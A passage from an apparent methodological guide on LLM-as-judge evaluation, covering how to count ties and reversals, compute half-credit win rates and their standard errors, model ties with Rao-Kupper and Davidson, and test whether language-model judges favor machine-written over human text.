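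Even ties declared by people don't all mean the same thing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at Chatbot Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Users declared ties in 11.4% of votes for the median pair, and in 21.1% when the models were nearly level. This supports half credit, because ties become more common as models get closer. Dropping ties made the differences between models look larger.

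*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two models are equally good. Rating systems like Elo move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. On three collections of real votes, skipping that update made predictions of later results 1 to 3% more accurate, although draws made up 30 to 40% of the votes. Draws may depend more on the question than on the models' relative strength. If both models answer an easy question perfectly, the user has little reason to prefer either, even if one model is stronger overall.

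### Offering "equal" and asking for a written analysis

An evaluator might hope that judges who find two summaries equal will call a tie instead of reversing their verdict when the order changes. Zarei and colleagues tested two changes that could help. They used the same summaries as before and the same eight settings, which combine four judges with two positions of the article.

Adding an "equal" option to the plain question about overall preference did not reliably reduce disagreement between the two orders. Reversals fell in seven settings, but the share of pairs with any disagreement rose in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article above, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% received "equal" in only one order, which raised total disagreement to 39.2%.

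Total disagreement counts a reversal and a single "equal" the same, though a single "equal" is only half as large a change. If a reversal counts as 1 and a single "equal" as 0.5, adding the "equal" option barely changed GPT-5-mini's disagreement, which went from 27.1 to 26.0 per hundred pairs. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the option, even though it used "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs.

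The second change was to have the judge first analyze each summary separately in writing, without naming a winner. Each analysis described how well the summary met four criteria: factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The researchers then gave the judge the same two analyses in both orders and asked for a verdict on each criterion.

Together, the "equal" option and the analysis cut total disagreement by 44 to 65%, compared with judging the four criteria without either. For GPT-4o-mini with the article below, disagreement fell from 82.2% to 61.1% with "equal" alone, 63.2% with the analysis alone, and 36.4% with both.

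These reductions overstate the improvement because they are measured against asking about separate criteria, which had usually made the judges less consistent. Compared with the plain forced choice, the full method lowered disagreement in seven of the eight settings but raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article above.

Greater consistency also came with far fewer winners. *Winner coverage*, the share of pairs on which the same text wins in both orders, was 37–73% with the analysis but no "equal" option, and fell to 9–29% when that option was added. The table shows the outcomes with the article below the summaries. The first column of numbers covers the plain forced choice about overall preference, and the other four cover the full method, pooled over the four criteria.

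| Judge | Same winner twice, plain | Same winner twice | Reversal | "Equal" once | "Equal" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 27.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.4% | 13.2% | 7.8% | 19.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 76.3% | 23.6% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 29.2% | 2.2% | 10.8% | 57.8% |

A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but could not show which system is better. With a coverage of 8.9%, the strict rule can only produce a half-credit win rate between about 45.5% and 54.5%, however different the systems are.

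Much of the gain came from criteria on which the summaries differed little. Capable models wrote all the summaries, and the judges usually called them equally fluent and coherent. Median disagreement was 4.0% on fluency but 42.7% on informativeness, and the informativeness figure is no better than many of the results for the plain question. Informativeness is also the criterion on which two summaries of equal length are most likely to differ.

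Among the pairs on which GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, 42 to 51% were reversals, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The new method had removed most of GPT-4o-mini's winners without making the remaining ones trustworthy. For GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, the reversal rate was 7 to 21%, so their remaining winners are more trustworthy.

Without human verdicts on these summaries, we don't know how many of the "equal" pairs really were equal. Under the plain question, pairs that the judges called equal in both orders scored 0.893 for similarity in meaning, somewhat higher than the 0.865 for pairs with a winner named in both orders. This is consistent with the "equal" pairs really being close, but two summaries can have similar wording and still differ in an important fact.

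How often a judge answers "equal" also depends on its settings. On the same pairs, GPT-OSS-120b gave that answer 12.7% of the time with low reasoning effort, 5.8% with medium and 2.3% with high. The researchers made only one run at each level, but an evaluator who changes the setting midway could mistake the shift in "equal" verdicts for a change in the systems.

### Which counts to report

The counts for all nine combinations of verdicts from the two orders, or four in a forced choice, are the most useful thing to publish beside a win rate, because readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer. If space is short, an evaluator can report the number of wins, losses, reversals toward each slot, pairs with one "equal" verdict (split by which text won the other verdict), pairs with two "equal" verdicts, and missing verdicts.

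Zarei and colleagues recommend three summary figures: total disagreement, winner coverage, and the share of reversals among pairs with a winner named in both orders. In the invented example of 100 pairs, total disagreement is 34% and winner coverage is 60%. The judge named a winner in both orders on 69 pairs and reversed itself on 9 of them, or 13%. The 63.75% win rate therefore rests mostly on stable preferences. The same win rate would deserve much less trust if winner coverage were 30%.

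Ties assigned to conflicting verdicts should never be included in a "wins or ties" figure unless they are also reported separately. If a judge always picked the first text, every pair would get conflicting verdicts, and any system would win or tie 100% of the time. Ties declared by the judge are safer to include, but only if people agree that the texts are about equal.

To check whether conflicting verdicts should count as ties, the evaluator can have people compare the texts in a random sample of tied pairs, shuffling the order of the texts and analyzing reversals separately from declared ties. If the reviewers mostly call the texts equal, or split evenly between candidate and reference, half credit is about right. If they prefer the candidate on 40 of 50 reversed pairs, the judge is missing real differences and the half-credit win rate is too low.

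## How do verdicts become a win rate, and how certain is it?

The evaluator scores each task 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie or 0 for a loss, and the average of these scores is the half-credit win rate. Its uncertainty depends mostly on the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, a win rate of 60% could easily be five points too high or too low.

Suppose a judge compares a system's texts with 200 human references in both orders and must always pick a winner. The system wins 90 pairs and loses 50, and the judge reverses its verdict on the other 60 when the order is swapped, so those count as ties. The table shows five ways to summarize these verdicts, where W, L and T are the numbers of wins, losses and ties in N pairs. The last column shows the results if the system had won 70 pairs and lost 70.

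| Measure | Formula | Example | Equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-credit win rate | (W + T/2) / N | 60% | 50% |
| Strict win rate | W / N | 45% | 35% |
| Wins or ties | (W + T) / N | 75% | 65% |
| Decisive win rate | W / (W + L) | 64.3% | 50% |
| Net difference | (W − L) / N | +20 points | 0 |

The system wins almost twice as often as it loses, but its strict win rate is below 50%. Comparing either the strict rate or the "wins or ties" rate with 50% isn't sensible, because an even match gives a strict rate of 35% and a "wins or ties" rate of 65%. The half-credit win rate is always 50% plus half the net difference, so the two contain the same information. In a forced choice, the half-credit rate also equals the system's share of all 400 verdicts.

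Recent papers use most of these measures. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) judges each pair in both orders and gives ties half credit. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) leaves ties out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) counts only outright wins when comparing the test scores of AI research systems, so two systems that tied on every task would both have a win rate of 0%. Zhao and colleagues, in their study of answers with added citations, report each side's win rate and the tie rate separately, so readers can calculate the other measures.

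Ding and colleagues compared their system with another for answering questions about scientific papers. On factual correctness, their system had 10 wins, 5 losses and 30 ties. They report a win rate of 66.7%, which leaves out the ties. Giving half credit for each tie lowers it to 55.6%, and the strict rate, which counts ties as non-wins, is 22.2%. The 66.7% is based on only 15 verdicts, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

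The choice of measure can change which competitor comes first. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, leaving out conflicting verdicts raised Gemma's accuracy from 50.4% to 89.5% but a Llama model's only from 57.6% to 84.7%, which put Gemma ahead. These are accuracies of judges, but the win rates of two systems can switch order in the same way if one system ties more often.

A win rate can also be computed from graded verdicts. *Before the Action* (2026) gives a text 1 point when it is significantly better, 0.75 when it is better and 0.5 for a tie, then averages the scores from the two orders. A system judged better, but not significantly better, on every task scores 75%, while its usual win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, would be 100%.

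### When some tasks count more than others

If a task has several references, the evaluator should first average the candidate's scores against them and then average over the tasks. Pooling all the comparisons gives more weight to tasks with more references. Suppose 100 tasks have one reference each and another 100 have four. If the system's win rate is 70% on the first group and 50% on the second, averaging by task gives 60%, but pooling the 500 comparisons gives 54%.

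In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) avoid unequal weights by comparing the system's text for each of 100 writing tasks with texts from the same six models. This is harder with human references, because the same six people would have to do every task. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* that a win rate depends on the quality of the opponents. Adding references from better writers therefore lowers a system's win rate even if the system stays the same.

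Task categories raise the same issue. Suppose the 200 tasks in the main example consist of 160 summaries and 40 letters, with win rates of 65% and 40%. Counting every task equally gives 60%, but counting the two categories equally gives 52.5%, because each letter then has four times the weight of a summary. If scores vary about as much in both categories, this weighting also raises the standard error from 2.9 to 3.6 points.

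Neither weighting is correct in general. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) defines the win rate as a weighted average over prompts, with weights that reflect the comparison the evaluator wants to make. In its example, a model has a 90% chance of winning on one prompt and a 60% chance on another, so equal weights give 75%. If the first kind of prompt made up 80% of real use, the relevant figure would be 84%. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise a system's developer could pick the average that looks best.

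### The standard error

The standard error estimates how much the win rate would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new tasks of the same kind. It requires one score per task. In the example, 90 scores are 1, 60 are 0.5 and 50 are 0:

```
average of the squared scores = (90 × 1 + 60 × 0.25 + 50 × 0) / 200 = 0.525
variance                      = 0.525 − 0.60² = 0.165
standard error                = √(0.165 / 200) = 0.029
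```

The standard error is 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 54.4% to 65.6%. With *w* as the half-credit win rate, the general formula is:

```
standard error = √( [w(1 − w) − T/(4N)] / N )
```

The 400 judge calls provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, because the second verdict on a pair partly repeats the first. Treating all 400 as independent would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 points, which is too small. If the judge had never reversed its verdict, the second call would have added nothing, and the correct standard error would have been 3.5 points.

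The choice of measure barely affects the strength of the evidence, because both win rates are about 3.5 standard errors above 50%. The decisive win rate is higher, at 64.3% compared with 60%, but it uses only 140 pairs and has a standard error of 4.0 points.

The formula fails when a system wins almost everything or there are few tasks. If a system wins all of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a system with a true win rate of 90% would win all 20 about one time in eight. A Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 84% to 100%.

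### Resampling tasks and writers

When each task has several references or the win rate uses unusual weights, bootstrapping the confidence interval is easier than deriving a formula for it. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the win rate for this new set, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these win rates form the confidence interval.

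The program has to resample whole tasks, each with all its references and both orders. Anand and colleagues use this kind of resampling for the differences between their judge's average scores.

Resampling single comparisons instead of whole tasks would make the win rate look too certain. Wu and colleagues have 600 comparisons, but only 100 texts from each system they test. At a win rate of 80%, treating the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If a text that beats one opponent always beats the other five, the correct figure is 4.0 points. The true standard error will usually fall between these two values, and resampling by task estimates it without assuming how similar the six verdicts are.

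The references add uncertainty if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about human writing beyond the reference set. If each task has one reference, each by a different person, resampling the tasks accounts for this because it also resamples the writers. But often a few people write many references each. If ten people wrote 20 each, one unusually weak writer would make 20 tasks easier to win.

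Suppose the system's win rate in the example typically differs by 10 points from one writer to the next. The standard error then rises from 2.9 to 4.2 points, and adding tasks by the same ten writers cannot bring it below 3.2. The evaluator can estimate this effect by resampling writers first and then tasks within each writer, though the estimate is rough with only ten writers. A shared pool of references needs similar care, since the same text may be used in many comparisons.

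An evaluator who limits the conclusion to these particular references can leave out the uncertainty about writers. Resampling can't show how the system would do against kinds of writers missing from the set. For example, if ten press officers wrote the references, the win rate is little evidence of how the system would do against novelists.

### Comparing two systems

Two systems that face the same references need a direct comparison of their scores on each task. Suppose a second system has a win rate of 57% on the same 200 tasks, three points below the first. Subtracting its score from the first system's score on each task might give these differences:

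| First system's score minus second system's | Tasks |
|---|---|
| +1 | 12 |
| +0.5 | 27 |
| 0 | 131 |
| −0.5 | 21 |
| −1 | 9 |

The average difference is 3 points, and its standard error is 2.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of almost 9 points to a deficit of almost 3. If the evaluator had treated the two win rates as unrelated, the standard error would have been about 4.1 points. Pairing the scores by task reduces the error because the systems tend to do well on the same tasks. A poor reference is easy for both to beat, and subtracting the scores removes that shared advantage.

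Checking whether the two systems' confidence intervals overlap ignores this benefit. Ayyagari (2026) warns in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that this check makes too many pairs look tied, and also warns against the opposite mistake of checking only whether each system is clearly above 50%. Systems with win rates of 80% and 78% may both clearly beat the references even if the data can't show which system is better.

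To plan a test, the evaluator needs the variance of the per-task differences, *s*², and the smallest gap worth detecting, *g*. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks is about:

```
N = 7.84 × s² / g²
```

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The table assumes that each system's scores vary as much as in the example. The columns show the correlation between the two systems' scores across tasks.

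| Gap in win rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,900 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 1,400 tasks |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 720 | 520 |
| 7 points | 530 | 370 | 260 |
| 10 points | 260 | 180 | 130 |

Detecting a 3-point gap therefore requires well over a thousand tasks, even with a fairly high correlation. The 7-point row matches the median improvement among published comparisons of win rates, and 200 tasks would often be too few to detect a gap of that size. An evaluator can estimate *s*² from a pilot with about 100 tasks.

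Ayyagari concludes that gaps below 3 points on the 500-task Arena-Hard benchmark are unsupported. The calculation here gives almost the same limit. With 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so a 3-point lead only just passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once the gap becomes significant is an invalid way to save tasks, because each extra check raises the risk of declaring a false winner. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a method that allows continuous checking and works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 on the candidate, multiplies it by, say, 1.2 after each win and 0.8 after each loss, and stops if it reaches 20. If the candidate's true win rate is 50% or less, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator also keeps a second stake, on the opponent,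 at the same time.

Their method has no ties, but a tie scored as 0.5 would leave the stake unchanged. With the mix of wins, ties and losses in the main example, the candidate's stake would typically reach 20 after about 115 tasks. The researchers also pick the prompts most likely to reveal a clear preference and correct the weights for this choice. They ranked models with about 7 to 22% of the total evaluation budget. However, a test that stops as soon as it finds the winner gives a poor estimate of how large the lead is.

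### When the same judge gives a different answer

Variation in the judge's own verdicts also adds uncertainty. Ayyagari measured it with four judges on one cloud platform, which compared texts from ten models with the fixed reference answers of Arena-Hard and of AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 tasks. Older GPT-4 models, not people, wrote those references. He repeated every call ten times with the same model version and a temperature of zero. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair, and how often the models in the top three or top five of Arena-Hard changed between runs.

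| Judge | Changed verdicts, Arena-Hard | Changed verdicts, AlpacaEval 2 | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not complete | 0% | 53% |

The ranges come from exact ties for the last spot in the group. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, yet its top five was often unstable because the models in fifth and sixth place were nearly level. Gemini changed far more verdicts, but its top three and top five stayed the same. A ranking's stability therefore depends on the gaps between systems as well as on the judge.

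Gemini's verdicts changed between runs on only a minority of pairs. On Arena-Hard, 87.5% of its verdicts stayed the same in all ten runs. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most changes canceled out over hundreds of tasks, so no judge's win rate for any model crossed 50% between runs.

If two runs of the judge disagree on 5% of pairs, the judge's randomness adds about 0.025 to the variance of each score. At a win rate of 60%, the total variance of single verdicts is 0.24, so nearly all of it comes from other sources. On 500 tasks, one run gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and averaging five runs reduces it only to 2.1. The ordinary standard error already includes the judge's randomness, so adding it separately would count it twice.

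Ayyagari's resampling gives a similar result. Of the nine pairs of neighboring models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six were too close to separate when he accounted for the limited number of prompts, and still six when he added the judge's variation. That variation alone would have left three pairs unresolved. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same comparison would therefore have produced a ranking with almost the same uncertainty.

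Repeated runs matter more when two systems have nearly equal win rates. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. Given how often Gemini changes its verdicts on average, their order should reverse by chance in a little over a third of runs, and it reversed in four of the ten.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result. Repeated runs help measure a judge's stability, but an evaluator who can obtain more tasks will usually gain more precision by adding them. Each repeated call must also reach the model, because a judge will appear more consistent than it is if the provider returns a stored answer. Ayyagari did not turn off this caching, so the true rates of inconsistency may be higher than reported.

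Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed about which model ranked higher in about 8 of the 45 pairs. A limit on answer length, which cut off about 13% of the candidates' answers, may explain part of this. Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings he had reason to expect, such as a newer model beating an older one. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. A standard error based on one judge doesn't account for disagreement between judges.

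In the main experiment, every comparison showed the reference first. A judge that favored the first slot would have lowered every model's win rate in all ten runs, so the finding that no model crossed 50% shows that the results were repeatable but doesn't rule out position bias. A small pilot swapped the order and found the same overall winner, but it compared two models of clearly different strength. Position bias would affect the rankings less than the win rates, since all ten models were shown in the same slot.

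### Estimating ties instead of fixing half credit

Half credit assumes that a tie is worth exactly half a win. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this a common heuristic and considers it more natural to model ties explicitly. Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model do so, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). Each gives the candidate a strength *c* and the reference a strength *r*, and adds one parameter for ties:

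```
Rao-Kupper
  win:   c / (c + κr)
  loss:  r / (κc + r)
  tie:   (κ² − 1)cr / [(c + κr)(κc + r)]

Davidson
  win:   c / (c + r + ν√(cr))
  loss:  r / (c + r + ν√(cr))
  tie:   ν√(cr) / (c + r + ν√(cr))
```

Rao and Kupper's model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with no ties, when κ is 1, and Davidson's does when ν is 0. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Rao and Kupper assume that a judge can't perceive small differences and calls a tie when the perceived gap is below a threshold. Davidson starts from the axiom in choice theory that the ratio of wins to losses must equal the ratio of the strengths, however many ties there are.

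These assumptions give different results on the same data. For 90 wins, 60 ties and 50 losses, Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 90/50 = 1.8 and a ν of 60/√(90 × 50), or about 0.89. Rao and Kupper's model gives a ratio of about 1.57 and a κ of about 1.91. A ratio of 1.8 means the candidate would win 64.3% of the time if there were no ties, which is the decisive win rate. The Rao-Kupper ratio corresponds to 61.0%, close to the half-credit figure of 60%. So for a single system, estimating a tie parameter does not avoid the choice between conventions, because Davidson's model in effect leaves the ties out when it measures strength, while Rao and Kupper's does not.

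Both models fit these three counts perfectly, so an evaluator can't tell from one system's data which is better. In this example, both predict about 31% ties between equal competitors, but if one competitor is nine times as strong as the other, Davidson's model predicts 21% ties and Rao and Kupper's predicts 12%. With results from several systems of different strengths, an evaluator can check which model's predictions are closer.

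*AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, applies this kind of test by setting aside 20% of the verdicts and keeping its tie parameter only if the parameter helps predict them. *Before the Action* uses Davidson's model for its ranking, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) implements both. Its data record only whether each model solved a problem, so two models tie when both are right or both are wrong.

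One tie parameter may be too few for a large collection of systems. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena and found errors above 10% for ties. They then let the tie parameter vary by pair, with each chatbot contributing to it, and the errors fell by a factor of about 100. Some chatbots apparently tie more often than their strength alone would explain, perhaps because they give similar answers. A test with only a few systems and a few hundred tasks would rarely have enough ties to estimate so many parameters.

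The models also work better for ties that the judge declares than for ties assigned to reversals. Suppose the judge must pick a winner, has the same preference *t* and position bias *b* on every pair (both in log-odds), and decides independently in each order. The chances of a win, an assigned tie and a loss are then in the proportions:

```
win : tie : loss  =  e^(2t) : (e^b + e^(−b)) × e^t : 1
```

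This is exactly Davidson's model with a strength ratio of *e*^(2*t*), so it counts the judge's preference twice, as the decisive win rate does. For assigned ties, the evaluator should therefore report the half-credit win rate or use a model that estimates position bias directly from the separate verdicts.

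## Can a language-model judge compare human and machine writing fairly?

A language-model judge often can't compare human and machine writing fairly. In several experiments, language-model judges favored machine-written text more than people did, and judging each pair in both orders doesn't correct this. The gap between the judges and people ranges from zero for one set of film summaries to more than 50 percentage points for product descriptions, so an evaluator needs some human verdicts to know how much it matters.

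A preference for machine-like prose, like a preference for length, follows the text into either slot. In the log-odds model, the judge's preference *t* then has two parts, the candidate's real advantage in quality, *q*, and a bonus for machine-like style, *m*:

```
candidate first:   q + m + b
candidate second:  q + m − b
```

Averaging the two orders removes the position bias *b* but leaves *q* + *m*. Adding tasks doesn't remove *m* either, because every candidate is machine-written and every reference is human, so the bonus for machine writing always favors the candidate.

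The bonus can even make a judge look more reliable. Suppose the two texts are equally good and *b* is 1. With no bonus, the judge's verdicts conflict on about 61% of pairs, and the rest split evenly between the two texts. With a bonus of 3, the candidate wins in both orders on 87% of pairs, and the verdicts conflict on only 13%. An evaluator who checked only for consistency would consider the judge with the bonus more reliable, although its half-credit win rate is 93% when it should be 50%.

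### Nine small judges and the human summary

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested language-model judges on human-written summaries from the CNN/DailyMail news and WikiSum datasets. They kept the 562 articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and had five small models summarize the same articles in about 100 words. Nine judges, the largest with about 12 billion parameters, then made over 94,000 judgments. Each judge saw the article with both summaries and had to name the better one. The researchers recorded conflicting verdicts as ties and noted whether the judge had picked the first or second summary.

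Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary. To see when they chose the machine's, the researchers measured how many words and short phrases the two summaries shared, averaging four standard overlap scores. Few machine summaries scored above 0.5, so the researchers also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases intact. Every judge except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the machine summary more often as the overlap fell. When the summaries were similar, the judges mostly chose by the order in which the summaries appeared. Mistral 7B, for instance, chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time when the overlap was above 0.5.

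The preference for summaries by the small Gemma 3 1B did not depend on the direction of the judge's position bias. Gemma 3 12B tended to choose the last summary and Mistral 7B the first, but both preferred the Gemma 3 1B summaries to a similar degree.

It is less clear how much of this is bias, because no people judged the summaries. People might often have agreed with the judges on the news articles, which came from CNN/DailyMail. In that collection, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The link with overlap doesn't settle the matter either, because a preference for machine style and a real difference in quality would both matter less as two summaries became more alike.

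### What people chose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) added the missing human comparison in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had language models write alternatives. The models wrote each product description from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human version, and each abstract from the rest of the paper.

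Five language models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing every pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each collection, made the same kind of choice without knowing which texts were machine-written. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | Text by | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
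| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

If people's choices measure quality, the difference in log-odds between the two columns estimates the bonus *m*. For GPT-4's texts, *m* is about 2.7 for products, 0.8 for papers and 0.5 for films. The bonus disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

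The product result is the most convincing, because people and models leaned in opposite directions. For films, the models wrote summaries from only a title and a year, so the two texts in a pair could differ in content as well as style. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for papers inconclusive, because models may write better abstracts. It also counted "no preference" against the machine text. People chose GPT-4's abstract in 60% of all answers (167 of 279), but in 65% of those that named a winner. If the 2025 version counts the same way, the gap for papers is somewhat smaller than it looks.

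GPT-4 picked the first film about 73% of the time. Because of this position bias, averaging the two orders probably understates its preference for machine-written summaries.

The question also differs from the one in a win-rate test. Better prose is a poor reason to choose between two advertisements for the same product, but a good reason when the question is which text is better. In a published reply, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argues that the human texts, especially amateur ones, may really have been less polished, and asks for a comparison with expert writers.

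### Newer systems, and judges that give marks

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues came close to that comparison in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight research projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too, from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two language models scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5.

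| Marked by | Human plans | Machine plans |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The researchers and the models gave the human plans nearly the same marks, so their disagreement was over the machine plans. On average, the researchers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the models preferred the machine plans in all eight.

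Both models also identified the author of every plan correctly, but the gap in marks doesn't seem to depend on recognizing the author. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 67% of the machine plans as machine-written and still marked them half a point higher. The models also didn't favor their own maker's text, since both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest marks.

The marking scheme may explain part of the gap. It rewards plans that list their tools precisely and address risks, and the machine plans tended to include exhaustive tool lists and a standard paragraph on risk. A judge that follows the scheme literally would give them high marks, whereas an experienced researcher may ignore the padding. The comparison also covered only eight projects, and the four researchers often disagreed.

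Fiction gives a similar but weaker result. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that Reddit users had written from prompts and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When 115 people rated the stories on 11 qualities, from fluency to surprise, the only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favored the machine stories. Llama 3.3 70B rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every machine story a perfect score on six of them.

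The count of 11 makes Llama look like a more extreme judge than it was. For overall creativity, Llama scored the two sets 0.10 points apart, and people scored them 0.11 apart. Llama's gap was significant only because its scores hardly varied. But its gap was larger than people's on nine of the qualities, and much larger on novelty (0.70 points against 0.15).

The human ratings are also hard to interpret, because 105 of the 115 raters were native speakers of Italian and the Italian versions of the human stories were translated by Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who read those versions was rating machine prose in both sets, which could have hidden a real difference in either direction. The two sets also came from different prompts, and nobody compared two stories directly.

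### Evidence against a general bias

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no preference for machine text when the content stayed the same. They took 4,000 pairs, each with a search query and a human-written passage, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant the original and rewritten passages were to the query. The rewritten ones received slightly more low ratings, if anything, even though the rewriter and the judge came from the same model family.

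This is good evidence that judges don't reward machine prose on every kind of question. But relevance depends mainly on content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve, and the judge saw one passage at a time. We can therefore infer little about a judge that has to pick the better of two summaries, partly on style.

The same study found a different bias, in which a language-model judge favored a language model's ranking of search results over one based on human ratings. The researchers built an ideal ranking from human relevance ratings. Under those ratings, it scored 0.892 out of 1, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the ratings instead, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and Flash's scored 0.947. Both rankings contained human-written passages, so prose style can't be the cause. The judge and the ranking model presumably made some of the same mistakes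 about relevance. A system compared with human references could gain in the same way by making the choices the judge would make.

Language-model judges can also favor human-written texts. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, they preferred the human references slightly more often than people did. And some machine texts are better than the human ones. In 2020, people preferred a model's summaries to the Reddit references, so a judge that agreed with them would not have been biased.

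### Telling bias from better writing

A high win rate can't distinguish a biased judge from a good system. The most direct test is to have people compare a sample of the same pairs, without names, and answer the same question. Overall agreement is not enough, because the direction of the errors matters. In this invented example, people prefer the reference on half of 200 pairs:

| | Judge picks reference | Judge picks candidate |
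|---|---|---|
| People prefer reference | 60 | 40 |
| People prefer candidate | 10 | 90 |

The judge agrees with people on 75% of the pairs, but it gives the candidate a win rate of 65% where people give it 50%. It is wrong on 40% of the pairs where people preferred the reference and on 10% of the pairs where they preferred the candidate. If it were wrong on 25% of each group, its agreement would still be 75%, but its win rate would match the human one. The evaluator should therefore compare the error rates in the two groups.

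Laurito and colleagues treat human preferences as an upper limit on how much of a model's preference real quality could explain, which assumes that people recognize the better text. That assumption fails if the model checks facts that a hurried reader skips. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concede that language models might be "superhuman" shoppers. Using raters who know the subject and have time to check the source makes it less likely that the model is responding to real quality that people missed.

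A second design keeps the content fixed and changes the style. A model rewrites the human text without adding or removing anything, and the judge compares the two versions. Ideally, a skilled person also rewrites the machine's text, because the judge might prefer any revised text. If the judge consistently prefers the machine's wording and people don't, the content can't be the reason. Someone has to check the rewrites, though, because a model that clarifies a sentence has improved the text as well as changed its style.

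The evaluator can also insert the same kind of factual error into some of the candidates and some of the references. A fair judge should penalize the error equally in both. This test needs few human verdicts because the evaluator knows where the errors are. But it tests only whether style affects how the judge treats factual errors, not whether the judge undervalues a good joke or an unusual opening.

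### Length and formatting

Machine texts are often longer and more heavily formatted than human ones, and judges tend to favor both traits. In the test by Zarei and colleagues, matching the lengths cut the longer summary's share of wins from about 74% to 57%. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges chose markdown over plain prose with the same content 73 to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people.

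But differences in length and layout can't be the whole explanation. The judges still favored machine writing when Fang and colleagues asked for summaries about as long as the human ones, and when the research plans all had the same template and layout.

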